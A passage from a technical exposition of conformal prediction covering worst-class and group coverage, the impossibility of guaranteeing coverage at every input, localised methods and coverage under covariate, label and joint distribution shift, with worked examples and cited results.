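When a class has no calibration examples, the classifier's weights can still help set its threshold. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Predicted Class Correction*, compare the weights that the network's last layer uses for each class. Classes with similar weights are easy to confuse and so tend to need a looser threshold. The method learns this relationship from classes with calibration data, applies a cautious version of it to the others, and then recalibrates to restore marginal coverage, which is the only exact guarantee. On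 ImageNet classes with no calibration data, coverage of the worst class rose by 5.8 points (confidence interval 0.6 to 11.0) at the same average set size. There was no improvement on iNaturalist-2018.

They also found that with fewer than about 35 test images per class, even a method given the test labels would show no gain in worst-class coverage, because the lowest of many noisy measurements mostly reflects noise. If 1,000 classes all had true coverage of 90% and ten test images each, one or two would have measured coverage of 50% or less by chance.

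### Equal coverage across groups of people

Prediction sets with 1−α marginal coverage can still have low coverage for a group of people, just as they can for a rare class. The Mondrian method also works for groups. We split the calibration data by age, sex or another attribute and compute a threshold for each group, and the same proof gives 1−α coverage within each. A person's group is usually known in advance, so one threshold applies to all of that person's candidate labels.

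*With Malice Towards None* (2019) argues for this standard, called equalized coverage. A decision maker can then trust a 90% set equally, whichever group the person belongs to. If the model is worse for a group, perhaps because it had fewer training examples, that group's prediction intervals are visibly wider. Under marginal calibration, the same weakness would cause extra errors, which are much harder to notice. The paper treats intervals with equal coverage and equal length as the ideal, and unequal lengths as a reason to collect more data.

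*Conformal Classification with Equalized Coverage for Adaptively Selected Groups* (2024) describes calibrating separately for every combination of attributes, but the data quickly run out as attributes are added. For example, four age bands, two sexes and five ethnic groups make 40 combinations, and each needs at least nine calibration examples for a 90% target.

### Equal coverage or equal set size?

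Equal coverage usually means larger sets for the group whose cases are harder. Suppose one group has only the easy inputs from the earlier three-label example and another has only the hard ones. A single threshold gives the easy group one-label sets with 98% coverage and the hard group two-label sets with 82% coverage. Randomised sets with exactly 90% coverage in each group contain an average of 0.92 labels for the easy group and 2.44 for the hard group. This removes the coverage gap but widens the difference in average set size from 1 label to about 1.5.

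Larger sets may be less helpful. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) tested this by giving people prediction sets to help with classification tasks. The sets mostly improved accuracy, but the improvement was more unequal when the sets had equal coverage across groups.

*Beyond Procedure* extended this work with language models in place of people. The models guessed occupations from photographs and short biographies, emotions from voice recordings, and income brackets from census data. For each group, the study compared the odds of a correct answer with and without a prediction set, adjusting for the difficulty of the case and how often the model followed the set. It measured unfairness as the largest ratio between two groups' gains, minus one, so a value of 10% means that one group's gain was 10% larger than another's.

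The study first checked whether language models reproduce the human results. Both sets of figures below are for the unfairness measure.

| Task | People, single threshold | People, threshold per group | Language model, single threshold | Language model, threshold per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation from photographs | 26% | 51% | 9.0% | 38% |
| Occupation from biographies | 12% | 33% | 6.9% | 8.1% |
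| Emotion from voice | 1.0% | 28% | 11% | 79% |

The ranking of the methods by fairness agrees in all three tasks, but the size of the differences does not, so the language model's results can suggest which method is fairer but not by how much.

The study then compared five conformal methods on all four tasks. In each task, methods with a smaller coverage gap between groups tended to be less fair by this measure, and methods with a smaller gap in set size tended to be fairer. Clustering the labels, as in Ding and colleagues' 2023 method, gave the best balance between fairness and usefulness. It doesn't use a person's group, but in the biography and voice tasks it narrowed the difference in set size between men and women, and it worked best with two clusters. Backward conformal prediction was the fairest method on photographs and biographies, but its sets were larger and helped less.

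These are correlations across only five methods per task, as the study partly acknowledges by calling for experiments that could establish causes. The human evidence covers two methods and three tasks, but it seems enough to reject the idea that equal coverage automatically leads to equal benefit.

Sets of equal size can have unequal coverage. If both groups in the three-label example always get their two most likely labels, coverage is 99% for one and 82% for the other. Someone who rules out every diagnosis missing from the set would make far more mistakes with the second group, so equal coverage matters more to that user than equal size. When a model is less accurate for one group, we can equalise both coverage and size only by giving the other group needlessly large sets. In the photograph task, accuracy differed by 22 points between age groups, and closing that gap would take a better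 model or better data.

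## Can coverage be guaranteed for every individual input?

Coverage for a class or group is still an average over its members, so it can fail for a smaller set of patients within it. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019), Barber, Candès and colleagues point out that each patient would prefer a guarantee that fits their own circumstances.

The requirement is

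P( Y′ ∈ C(x) | X′ = x ) ≥ 1 − α, for every input x that can occur and every distribution.

The coverage probability still averages over the n labelled examples and the label of the new input, but no longer over the new input itself. The trivial procedure, which randomly returns either all K labels or none, meets this requirement. When inputs never repeat, no procedure that meets the requirement does better.

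### The impossibility result

*Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) traces the first result of this kind to the 2005 book by Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer. Vovk in 2012 and Lei and Wasserman in 2014 then proved that, for numerical labels, any distribution-free method that guarantees coverage for every individual input gives intervals of infinite expected length at almost every input whose exact value has probability zero. For example, weights near 70 kg are common, but on a continuous scale any exact weight has probability zero.

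Tibshirani and colleagues prove a version for finite lists of labels. If x₀ can occur but has no probability mass, the expected number of labels in C(x₀) is at least K(1−α). This bound holds for every distribution, including very easy ones. With 1,000 labels and a 90% target, a method that meets the requirement must therefore return at least 900 labels on average, even for a clear photograph of a flamingo.

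The proof has four steps.

1. Let P be the true distribution. Build a second distribution P* that agrees with P everywhere except at x₀, where it makes all K labels equally likely.
2. A sample of n examples contains x₀ with probability zero, so the sample has the same distribution under P and P*. The set C(x₀) depends only on the sample and perhaps some coin tosses, so it also has the same distribution under both.
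3. The method must cover the label at x₀ under P* too. There the label is uniform and independent of the sample, so a set of m labels contains it with probability m/K. Coverage at x₀ is therefore the expected size of C(x₀) divided by K, and this must be at least 1−α.
4. The expected size is then at least K(1−α) under P*, and by step 2 it is the same under P.

Angelopoulos and colleagues give a proof that works even if the guarantee allows exceptions that have probability zero, such as the altered input. They alter P so that a small fraction ε of the data consists of one fixed pair (x₀, y). Since x₀ now has positive probability, the guarantee must hold there. The label at x₀ is always y, so the method must include y at x₀ with probability at least 1−α.

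A sample of n examples from the altered distribution contains the added pair with probability at most nε, so under P the method must include y with probability at least 1−α−nε. With α = 0.1, n = 1,000 and ε equal to one in a million, this is 89.9%. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, the probability must be at least 1−α for every label y, however implausible. Summing over the K labels again gives an expected set size of at least K(1−α).

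### Why repeated inputs escape

The bound comes from requiring validity for *every* distribution at inputs the sample never contains. Without further assumptions, the labels at other inputs, however close, carry no information about the labels at x₀. The bound is therefore the same for any model and sample size, with or without conformal prediction.

An assumption that connects different inputs removes the problem, because it rules out P*. Tibshirani and colleagues give the example of linear regression with normally distributed errors of constant variance. The textbook prediction interval then has exactly 1−α coverage at every x, because data from other inputs can be used to estimate the label's distribution at x.

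Coverage can also be guaranteed at inputs that repeat, because a change to the labels at a common input would show up in the sample. For example, if the input consists of the answers to five yes/no questions, there are only 32 possible inputs, and we can calibrate a separate threshold for each one, as we can for each class. The same proof then gives 1−α coverage at every input that has positive probability. As with rare classes, the prediction set for an input with too few calibration examples contains every label.

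There is no sharp boundary between the two cases. If x₀ has a small probability p, a sample of size n contains it with probability at most np, and the four-step proof gives an expected set size of at least K(1−α−np). With p equal to one in a million, n = 10,000 and α = 0.1, this bound is still 890 labels out of 1,000. The number of possible digital photographs is finite, so in principle each one could repeat, but this doesn't help when new photographs practically never match old ones.

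Guaranteeing coverage at every input requires larger prediction sets when the distribution is unknown. In the earlier example with easy and hard inputs and three labels, someone who knows the probabilities can cover 90% at every input with an average of 1.68 labels. A distribution-free method needs an average of at least 2.7 if inputs never repeat. The adaptive score APS can only approximate the ideal rule, which uses the true probabilities.

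### Coverage on every large subset

One compromise is to ignore very small groups. Barber and colleagues require coverage of at least 1−α on every subset of inputs that has probability at least δ, for every distribution. Setting δ = 1 gives ordinary marginal coverage, and letting δ shrink to zero gives coverage for each input. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, every subset that contains at least 5% of the population must have at least 90% coverage, even if nobody specified it in advance.

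Running any conformal method with marginal coverage of 1−αδ is a crude way to guarantee coverage of at least 1−α on every subset that contains at least a fraction δ of inputs. With α = 10% and δ = 5%, the marginal coverage is 99.5%, so errors occur in at most 0.5% of all cases. Even if every error falls within one subset with 5% of the inputs, the error rate there is at most 0.5/5, or 10%.

This does nothing to adapt the sets to difficult inputs, and one would hope for something cleverer. But Barber and colleagues prove that hardly anything better exists. Let L(t) be the smallest average set size that gives marginal coverage t when the distribution is known. If inputs never repeat, any method that meets the δ requirement has an average size of at least

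the minimum over c between 0 and 1 of (1−α)/(1−cα) × L(1−cαδ).

With c = 1 the expression is L(1−αδ), the size of the best sets with 99.5% marginal coverage. With c = 0 it is the size of the trivial procedure. Values in between correspond to running a marginal method at 1−cαδ and replacing some of its sets at random with empty ones. The theorem concerns numerical labels and the length of intervals, but the same argument works when size is measured by the number of labels.

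In the three-label example, L is 2.0 at 99% coverage and 3.0 at 100%, so L(99.5%) is 2.5. The minimum is at c = 1.

| Requirement at a 90% target | Average set size |
|---|---|
| Marginal coverage, known probabilities | 1.5 |
| Coverage at every input, known probabilities | 1.68 |
| Coverage on every subset with probability at least 5%, distribution-free | at least 2.5 |
| Coverage at every input, distribution-free | at least 2.7 |

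Dropping all subsets smaller than 5% therefore saves at most 0.2 labels.

This follows from a lemma. A method that covers 1−α of every large subset of *inputs*, for every distribution, must also cover 1−α of every large collection of *input–label pairs*. Such a collection can consist entirely of cases in which an improbable label occurred. In the three-label example, the two unlikely labels on easy inputs make up 1% of cases, and the third label on four ninths of the hard inputs makes up another 4%. The method must include the true label in 90% of these cases, even though an efficient predictor would leave those labels out.

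To prove the lemma, we draw a very large list of M examples from P and let Q be the distribution that picks entries from this list at random. No input appears twice on the list, so under Q each input has only one possible label, and any collection of input-label pairs corresponds to a subset of inputs. If the collection has probability above δ under P, the matching subset almost certainly has probability above δ under Q, so the guarantee applies to it.

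Draws from Q are also almost impossible to tell apart from draws from P, because a small sample from such a long list is very unlikely to contain the same entry twice. With n = 1,000 and a list of a billion entries, the chance of a repeat among the n+1 draws is about 0.05%. Any coverage that holds under Q therefore also holds under P, up to an error that shrinks to zero as the list grows.

### Limiting the family of subsets

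The proof requires the guarantee to hold even for subsets such as an arbitrary selection of scattered points from the list. Patients care more about coverage for people who resemble them, so Barber and colleagues also consider limited families of subsets, such as the family of all balls, where a ball contains the inputs within some distance of a centre.

Their method computes a separate conformal threshold for each subset in the family that contains enough calibration examples. It then gives a new input the largest threshold among the subsets that contain it. This guarantees the required coverage on every subset in the family that has probability at least δ, but the computation may be infeasible because the family can be infinite.

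Whether the resulting sets are useful depends on how rich the family is. Barber and colleagues measure this richness by the family's VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points from which the family can pick out every subset. For balls in d dimensions, the VC dimension is d+1.

If the family can do this for almost every choice of 2n+2 points, limiting the subsets doesn't help, because any method that is valid for all exchangeable data is still subject to the same lower bound. A 224 × 224 colour photograph consists of 150,528 numbers, so for balls in pixel space this applies with up to about 75,000 labelled examples.

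At the other extreme, their method gives close to the best intervals of its type when the VC dimension is small compared with δn/(log n)². Balls in ten dimensions have a VC dimension of 11. With δ = 0.05, δn/(log n)² is only about 1 for 1,000 calibration examples and about 38 for 100,000. The theorem leaves a constant unspecified, so these figures are only a rough guide, but even ten features appear to require a lot of data.

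The simplest family is a fixed division of the input space into bins, which we can calibrate separately, as with groups of people. Small bins soon have too little data, since splitting each of ten features in two already makes 1,024 bins.

### Chosen groups and weightings

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, found a way to handle overlapping groups without taking the largest of several thresholds. They rewrite coverage at every input as a condition on averages. Let the coverage indicator be 1 if C(X′) contains Y′ and 0 otherwise. Coverage is exactly 1−α at almost every input if and only if

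the average of f(X′) × (coverage indicator − (1−α)) is zero for every weighting function f.

With f equal to 1 everywhere, this is marginal coverage. If f is 1 for people over 70 and 0 for everyone else, it is coverage among people over 70. If f decreases smoothly with distance from some input, it is coverage near that input. The impossibility result applies when f can be anything, so Gibbs and colleagues let the user choose d basic weightings and require the condition to hold for all combinations of them.

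Their method replaces the single threshold with a function g(x), a weighted sum of the same d basic functions, and fits it by quantile regression. The loss is 1−α per unit of distance for scores above the threshold and α per unit for scores below it. At α = 0.1, a score above the threshold adds nine times as much loss as one equally far below, so the best constant threshold has about nine scores below it for each one above. With a constant threshold, the method is ordinary split conformal prediction.

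To decide whether to keep label y at a new input x, we add x with the score s(x, y) to the calibration data and fit g to all n+1 examples. We keep y if s(x, y) is no larger than g(x).

The coverage proof uses the fact that g minimises the total loss, so moving g slightly in the direction of any allowed f can't reduce that loss. If no score lies exactly on the fitted threshold, it follows that f(Xᵢ) × (coverage indicator − (1−α)) sums to zero over the n+1 examples. When y is the true label, the new example is exchangeable with the others, so the expected value of its own term is also zero. Scores on the threshold count as covered, which can only raise coverage when f is non-negative.

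For groups, Gibbs and colleagues obtain coverage of at least 1−α in every group, however the groups overlap. If the scores have a continuous distribution, coverage in a group G is also at most

1 − α + (number of groups) / ((n+1) × probability of G).

A randomised version gives exactly 1−α.

The earlier example with four age bands, two sexes and five ethnic groups had 40 combinations, each needing its own calibration data. Here we can use the 11 overlapping groups directly. With 2,000 calibration examples and a 90% target, a group that makes up 20% of the population has coverage between 90% and 92.7%. The guarantee does not extend to the combinations, so older women from one ethnic group could still have low coverage.

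In simulations, ordinary quantile regression on the calibration data alone fell noticeably short of the target coverage when d was 5% or 10% of n. The version of Gibbs and colleagues, which also includes the new input in the fit, stayed close to the target.

Adding more and more weightings doesn't avoid the impossibility result. Once d reaches n+1, the fitted function can pass through every score, including any score we try for the new input, so the set contains every label. For very rich classes, Gibbs and colleagues add a penalty that keeps g smooth. Coverage then deviates from the target, but they show how to estimate the deviation for each weighting from the fitted function. In a simulation with two bell-shaped weightings, the estimated coverage matched the observed coverage. A user would learn, for example, that coverage near a certain kind of patient is 86% instead of 90%. I think such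 estimates are often more useful than a guarantee for a few broad groups, since they show where the predictor is weak.

### Localised conformal prediction

Localised methods set the threshold mostly from calibration examples that resemble the new input. Guan's 2023 version weights each calibration example according to its distance from the new input. Barber and Tibshirani note that it has marginal coverage and, in practice, roughly even coverage across inputs, but that no finite-sample theory supports the latter. The new input is always at the centre of its own neighbourhood, which breaks the symmetry between it and the calibration examples, so the method has to correct the error level.

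Hore and Barber (2023), in *Conformal prediction with local weights*, avoid the correction by choosing the centre at random. They draw a point close to the new input, then weight the calibration examples and the new input by their distance from that point. Given this centre, the new input behaves like a draw from the population with extra weight on inputs near the centre. Weighting the calibration examples the same way makes them comparable with the new input, so marginal coverage is at least 1−α for every distribution.

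If the weights are equal within a distance h of the centre and zero beyond it, the threshold is the ordinary conformal threshold for the calibration examples within that distance. Because the centre is random, two patients with identical records can get different sets.

Hore and Barber prove approximate coverage guarantees over neighbourhoods without assumptions about the distribution. To guarantee anything about a single input, we need to assume that neighbouring inputs behave alike. Conrad, Isaev and colleagues (2026) assume in *Beyond Marginal Validity* that the score distributions at two inputs differ by at most a constant times (distance between them)^β. This rules out the isolated change at one input that the impossibility proof relies on.

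For numerical labels, and under some further conditions on the inputs and the scores, they bound the coverage error at inputs near the random centre by a constant times

h^β + √(log(4/η) / (n p h^d)) + log(4/η) / (n p h^d),

where d is the number of input dimensions, p is a lower bound on the density of the inputs and η is the probability that the bound fails. The first term is the error from treating a whole neighbourhood as if it were one input, and it shrinks with h. The other terms reflect the number of calibration examples in the neighbourhood, roughly n p h^d, and they grow as h shrinks.

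With the best choice of h, the error falls like n^(−β/(2β+d)), apart from logarithmic factors. When β = 1, halving the error takes 16 times as much data in two dimensions and about 4,000 times as much in ten. If 10,000 examples are spread evenly over a ten-dimensional cube, even a box-shaped neighbourhood that spans half the range of every feature contains only about ten of them.

A good score reduces the need for localisation. Conrad and colleagues show that the first term disappears if the score's 1−α quantile is the same at every input, but the error from estimating such a score takes its place.

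### Unstable set sizes

Small neighbourhoods also make the size of the prediction sets depend heavily on which calibration examples the user has. Min, Peng and Zou (2026), in *Stable Localized Conformal Prediction via Transduction*, measure this by computing the average prediction set size for each calibration set and how much that average varies between calibration sets. The expected set size doesn't show this variation because it averages over calibration sets.

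Experiments published in May 2026 tested a localised method on two collections of medical images, with a 90% coverage target and only 30 calibration examples. Each experiment was repeated 50 times. A comparison added true labels for another 1,000 images to the calibration data.

| Images | Calibration examples | Average set size | Standard deviation across calibration sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 30 | 2.32 | 0.68 |
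| Skin lesions | 1,030 | 1.70 | 0.06 |
| Kidney tissue | 30 | 4.30 | 0.83 |
| Kidney tissue | 1,030 | 4.06 | 0.12 |

For skin lesions, one hospital might get sets averaging about 1.6 labels and another might get sets averaging 3.0, although both use the same classifier and method.

Localisation is only part of the cause. With 30 examples, the threshold is the 28th smallest score, which is noisy for any method. The choice of score also matters. A score built on estimated quantiles gave a standard deviation of 0.15 on the skin images and 0.72 on the kidney images. In a simulation with numerical labels, the standard deviation of the localised method's average interval length fell from 1.12 with 30 examples to 0.50 with 100 and 0.25 with 500.

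Min and colleagues reduce the variation by using a larger labelled dataset from a related task and unlabelled inputs from the task at hand. In the same simulation with 30 examples, this lowered the standard deviation from 1.12 to 0.88 when the procedure set its tuning parameter automatically. The procedure keeps the threshold within a tolerance that the user sets, and the exact guarantee weakens by the same amount. With their tolerance of two percentage points, the procedure guarantees only 88% marginal coverage for a 90% target.

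## What happens to the guarantee when new data differ from the old?

The guarantees so far hold for any distribution, but they require the calibration data and the new data to be exchangeable. If they are not, the coverage proof fails.

In the example with easy and hard inputs, the threshold rule covers 98% of the easy ones and 82% of the hard ones, which gives 90% overall when half of the inputs are hard. If the rule stays the same but 80% of new inputs are hard, coverage falls to 0.2 × 98% + 0.8 × 82% = 85.2%. If only 20% are hard, it rises to 94.8%.

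A rule with exactly 90% coverage at every input would keep 90% coverage on average however the mix of inputs changed. But no distribution-free method can give such coverage with useful sets when inputs never repeat, so the user has to know something about how the new data differ to keep the guarantee.

### When only the mix of inputs changes

Under *covariate shift*, the frequencies of the inputs change but the label probabilities p(y|x) do not. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, restore the guarantee by weighting each calibration score. The weight w(x) is the frequency of input x in the new data divided by its frequency in the old data. For a new input x, the threshold is the smallest t for which

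(total weight of calibration examples with scores ≤ t) ≥ (1−α) × (w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x)).

If no t is large enough, the set contains every label. With equal weights, this is the usual conformal threshold.

When the share of hard inputs rises from 50% to 80%, each hard input gets weight 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and each easy one 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Ten easy and nine hard calibration examples then have a total weight of 18.4. A hard new input raises the total to 20, so for a 90% target the calibration examples at or below the threshold must have a total weight of at least 18. The examples above it can weigh at most 0.4, which is one easy example and no hard ones. For an easy new input, three easy examples can be above the threshold. The threshold therefore depends on the new input, even though the calibration scores are fixed.

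The proof again uses the unordered bag of n+1 examples, one from the new distribution and the rest from the old. Placing an example in the last position multiplies the likelihood of the sequence by that example's weight. Its chance of being the new one is therefore its weight divided by the sum of all n+1 weights, so the prediction set built with the weighted threshold contains the true label with probability at least 1−α. Multiplying every weight by the same constant does not change these chances, so the user only needs to know the weights up to a constant factor.

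Weighting can't help with inputs that never occurred in the old data, and it works badly for those that were very rare. With 1,000 calibration examples whose weights average 1 and a 90% coverage target, a new input with a weight above about 111 gets a prediction set containing every label. Unequal weights also make the threshold noisier. A common rule of thumb for the effective number of examples is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. By this measure, the 19 examples above are equivalent to about 14 equally weighted ones.

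### Estimating the weights

Users rarely know the weights, but they can estimate them from unlabelled new inputs. For example, they can train a second classifier to tell new inputs from old ones. If this classifier predicts that an input is new with probability p, the input's estimated weight is p/(1−p), up to a constant factor.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the guarantee on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, with five features and a numerical label. They resampled the test data to create a known covariate shift and averaged results over 5,000 random splits, with a 90% coverage target.

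| Test data | Weights | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | none | 90.2% |
| Shifted | none | 82.2% |
| Shifted | true | 90.8% |
| Shifted | estimated by logistic regression | 91.0% |
| Shifted | estimated by random forest | 91.0% |

The test was fairly easy, with only five features and a shift of exactly the form that logistic regression assumes. The random forest sometimes estimated a probability of exactly 1 that an input was new, which means an infinite weight, so the experimenters limited its estimates to between 0.01 and 0.99. Its intervals were also more variable and occasionally much longer. The ratio is much harder to estimate for images and other inputs with thousands of features. Estimating it is easier if the user knows what caused the shift. For example, if only the mix of ancestries in a genetic study has changed, the weights can be ratios of ancestry frequencies,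 with no need to model the genetic measurements.

With wrong weights, the guarantee weakens by an amount that depends on the error. Barber and Tibshirani give a bound proved by Lei and Candès in 2021. If we scale the estimated weights to average 1 over the old data, coverage is at least

1 − α − ½ × (average over the old data of |estimated weight − true weight|).

Suppose the user believes that 70% of new inputs are hard when the true share is 80%. The estimated weights are 0.6 and 1.4 instead of 0.4 and 1.6, so the guarantee drops from 90% to 80%. With plenty of calibration data and random tie-breaking, the threshold rule's actual coverage would still be about 88.9%. The guarantee is lower because it must hold even for a score that fails completely on the inputs whose frequency the user got wrong.

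### When only the class frequencies change

Under *label shift*, the class frequencies change, but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. This is a natural assumption when the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. An epidemic makes the disease more common without changing its symptoms.

A single threshold for all classes can lose its coverage when class frequencies change. In the earlier two-class example from Sadinle and colleagues, the smallest sets with 90% overall coverage covered 94% of the common class and 9% of the rare one, which made up 5% of cases. If the rare class grows to 30% of cases, overall coverage falls to about 69%. Using a separate threshold for each class keeps coverage at 90% in both, without an estimate of the new class frequencies.

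*Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) also adapts the weighted threshold. The weight of each calibration example is the frequency of its class in the new data divided by that in the old data. The new example's label is unknown, so the method computes a threshold for each candidate label, including that label's weight in the total. The method pools calibration data from all classes, and with the true weights its marginal coverage is at least 1−α at any sample size.

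Unlabelled new inputs can also be used to estimate the weights under label shift. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones, rates that stay fixed under label shift. If it flags 31% of new patients, the share q who are sick satisfies 0.8q + 0.1(1−q) = 0.31, so q is 30%. If 10% of the old patients were sick, sick examples get weight 3 and healthy ones about 0.78. This method needs only one weight per class, which is usually far easier to estimate than a ratio for every possible input.

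When the weights are estimated, Podkopaev and Ramdas prove coverage only in the limit of large samples. In their experiment on wine quality, the three class frequencies changed from 10%, 40% and 50% to 40%, 50% and 10%. Coverage with the true weights was close to the target. Coverage with estimated weights was slightly worse, but better than with no correction.

Correcting for the wrong kind of shift can give worse coverage than making no correction. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, simulated pure label shift with 60 classes and a 90% target. With the simple probability-based score, a single unweighted threshold covered 88.7% of the worst class, and class-wise thresholds covered 89.2%. Weighting by input frequencies, as if this were covariate shift, lowered worst-class coverage to 79.9%.

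### Gradual or unknown drift

Sometimes the user knows only that recent data resemble the new data more than older data do. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) uses weights fixed in advance, such as larger weights for recent examples. The weights, including one for the new example, add up to 1, and no weight may exceed the new example's. The user does not need to know how the data shifted, and if the data are exchangeable, coverage still meets the target.

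The bound on lost coverage uses the *total variation distance* between two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Coverage is at least

1 − α − Σ wₖ × (distance between the original data and the data with example k and the new example swapped).

If the examples are independent, each of these distances is at most twice the distance between the distributions of example k and the new example.

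Suppose there are 1,000 calibration examples, and the distribution of the one collected k steps ago is at a distance of 0.0005k from the distribution of the new example. With equal weights, the average distance is about 0.25, so coverage could fall by up to 50 points, which lowers the guarantee from 90% to 40%. If each step back in time multiplies the weight by 0.99, the weighted average age of the data is about 99 steps, the largest loss of coverage is about 10 points, and the guarantee is about 80%. With a factor of 0.95, the guarantee is 88%, but the effective number of calibration examples is only about 39. With a factor below 0.9, the new example has more than a tenth of the total weight, so every set contains every label.

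In practice, nobody knows these distances, so the bound is more useful for choosing weights than for stating a coverage level. The bound is also pessimistic, because only changes that affect the scores can change coverage, and some of those raise it.

Barber and Tibshirani derive both this bound and the one for estimated weights from a single theorem. The user first chooses what partial information to reveal about the n+1 examples. It must include at least the unordered bag of examples. The user then states how likely each arrangement of the data is, given that information. A label's p-value is the stated probability of a score at least as large as the observed one. The chance of missing the true label is at most α plus the total variation distance between the true joint distribution and one built from the stated probabilities.

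Ordinary conformal prediction conditions on the examples without their order and treats all orders as equally likely. This is correct for exchangeable data, so the distance between the assumed and true distributions is zero. Weighted conformal prediction conditions on the same information but gives more probability to orders that end with a high-weight example. The method for drift conditions on the data after a random swap of the new example with an old one.

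The framework also covers data whose collection depends on earlier results, as when a chemist uses the results so far to choose which molecule to test next. Because the chemist knows the rule for choosing molecules and the unknown label probabilities cancel out, they can calculate the probability of each order of the data exactly.

The theorem gives a new bound for when the calibration data drift and the new data have also shifted. Coverage falls below its target by at most the average error in the weights, measured against each calibration example's own distribution, plus the average distance of those distributions from their mixture. Suppose the target is 90%, and 40% of inputs were hard in one half of the calibration data, 60% were hard in the other, and 80% are hard now. With weights based on the pooled data, the bound guarantees only 70% coverage. But a large weighted sample would have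 the right mix of inputs, so actual coverage would be close to 90% with random tie-breaking.

If the true label arrives after each prediction, an online method introduced by Gibbs and Candès in 2021 can handle arbitrary drift in the data. However, it guarantees coverage only on average over the stream, which a trivial predictor that ignores the input can also achieve.

### When both inputs and labels may change

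Under *joint shift*, any part of the distribution may change. Han and colleagues ask whether unlabelled new data are then enough to build useful prediction sets that cover every class. They assume the user knows the old distribution exactly and has unlimited unlabelled new inputs.

Suppose 10% of the new inputs show an unfamiliar pattern, and either none or all of them belong to class c. In both cases, class c also accounts for another 10% of inputs, of a familiar kind. The unlabelled inputs are the same in both cases, so any method that uses only them and the old data must return the same sets, apart from random choices.

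In the second scenario, half of class c shows the unfamiliar pattern, so covering 90% of the class requires including c in the prediction sets for at least 80% of the unfamiliar inputs. In the first scenario, those extra labels are useless and increase the average set size by 0.08 labels.

The prediction sets must be larger if every class is in doubt. Suppose there are 100 classes, the unfamiliar 10% of inputs could all belong to any single class, and the familiar 90% are spread evenly over the classes. The same calculation applies to each class, so a method that is valid in every case must return about 89 of the 100 labels on average for the unfamiliar inputs. More unlabelled data cannot lower this number, but assuming covariate shift or label shift can, because either assumption rules out most of these possibilities.

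### How many new labels are needed

With labelled examples from the new distribution, the user can set new class-wise thresholds. Han and colleagues want all K classes to reach their target coverage together, with probability at least 1−δ over the new labels. They use the stricter kind of threshold, based on the binomial distribution, that gives assurance about a particular calibration set, and they divide the permitted failure probability among the classes. A class needs at least m new labels for a finite threshold, where

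(1−α)^m ≤ δ/(2K).

For a 90% target and δ = 5%, this is 74 labels per class with 60 classes (4,440 in total) and 91 per class with 345 classes (31,395 in total).

Estimating the thresholds accurately takes more labels. With K classes, if each threshold must be within ε of the smallest valid one, the number of labels per class grows in proportion to log K / ε², so halving the error takes four times as many. This assumes a fixed failure probability and scores that are reasonably dense near the threshold. Han and colleagues also prove that no method based on class-wise thresholds can improve on this rate in the worst case if it fixes equal numbers of labels per class in advance.

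The proof of the lower limit groups the classes into pairs. In each pair, one class has a slightly higher threshold than the other, and the user does not know which. Finding out takes about 1/ε² labels, and getting every pair right at once adds the factor log K.

Rare classes further increase the number of labels needed if the user can't choose which classes to label. In a simulation with 345 classes, where the most common class was ten times as frequent as the rarest, labelling 31,395 random examples left 59% of the thresholds infinite on average.

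### Experiments on real shifts

Han and colleagues also measured how well thresholds set on old data carry over to new data, with a 90% target. The tasks were recognising human actions from body movements and classifying images. The table compares a single threshold with class-wise thresholds, both set only on old data.

| Old data → new data | Classes | Overall coverage, single | Overall coverage, class-wise | Worst class, single | Worst class, class-wise | Average size, single | Average size, class-wise |
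|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions → same actions by other people | 60 | 88.1% | 88.1% | 69.9% | 77.2% | 3.85 | 4.74 |
| Actions → another dataset and sensor | 5 | 50.1% | 49.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Clean images → images with added noise | 100 | 83.8% | 82.4% | 38.7% | 66.9% | 2.56 | 3.61 |
| Clip art → photographs | 65 | 98.1% | 97.4% | 19.2% | 86.4% | 1.56 | 3.31 |
| Sketches → photographs | 345 | 97.2% | 94.5% | 45.6% | 61.7% | 4.88 | 13.93 |

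Overall coverage could be high even when coverage of one class was very low. After calibration on clip art, overall coverage on photographs was 98.1%, but one class had only 19.2%. Using the old data to set a separate threshold for each class usually helped the worst class, but it did almost nothing when the sensor changed. For sketches and photographs, it raised coverage of the worst class but lowered average coverage over the weakest tenth of classes from 86.9% to 78.0%, and the sets nearly tripled in size. Han and colleagues found nothing in the old thresholds that would have let a user predict which of these outcomes to expect.

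The experiment with other people's actions also tested thresholds computed from new labels. With 19 new labels per class, ordinary class-wise thresholds gave 75.7% coverage in the weakest tenth of classes, compared with 79.3% for thresholds from the old data. The old data were biased but had about 334 calibration examples per class, and the new data needed about 42 labels per class to do better. With 79 labels per class, the stricter thresholds, which protect all 60 classes at once, gave sets 4.4 times as large as the ordinary thresholds did. With 149 labels per class, the sets were 2.25 times as large.

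Overall coverage is much easier to restore. A single threshold set on 100 labelled examples of the new data has the usual marginal guarantee, however the data have changed.

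## Can one give a distribution-free confidence interval for a label's probability?

Unlike a prediction set, which is meant to contain the label, a confidence interval is meant to contain the label's probability π(x). Barber (2020) asks whether such an interval can be valid for every distribution, assuming only that the old and new data are independent draws from it. Valid intervals exist, but they stay wide however much data we collect if inputs never repeat and labels are noisy.

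As before, the interval C(X′) only has to contain π(X′) with probability at least 1−α on average over new inputs, for every distribution of inputs and 0/1 labels. C(x) may be random and may have gaps, in which case its length is the total length of its pieces.

Barber cites a 1997 result by Low about a stricter requirement, that an interval cover the function at a fixed point x. Such an interval can't become narrower when the function is smoother than the user assumed. Later work found that covering most points instead of every point allows some adaptation. One might therefore hope that averaging over inputs would also make short intervals possible in the distribution-free setting.

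### The interval must also cover the label

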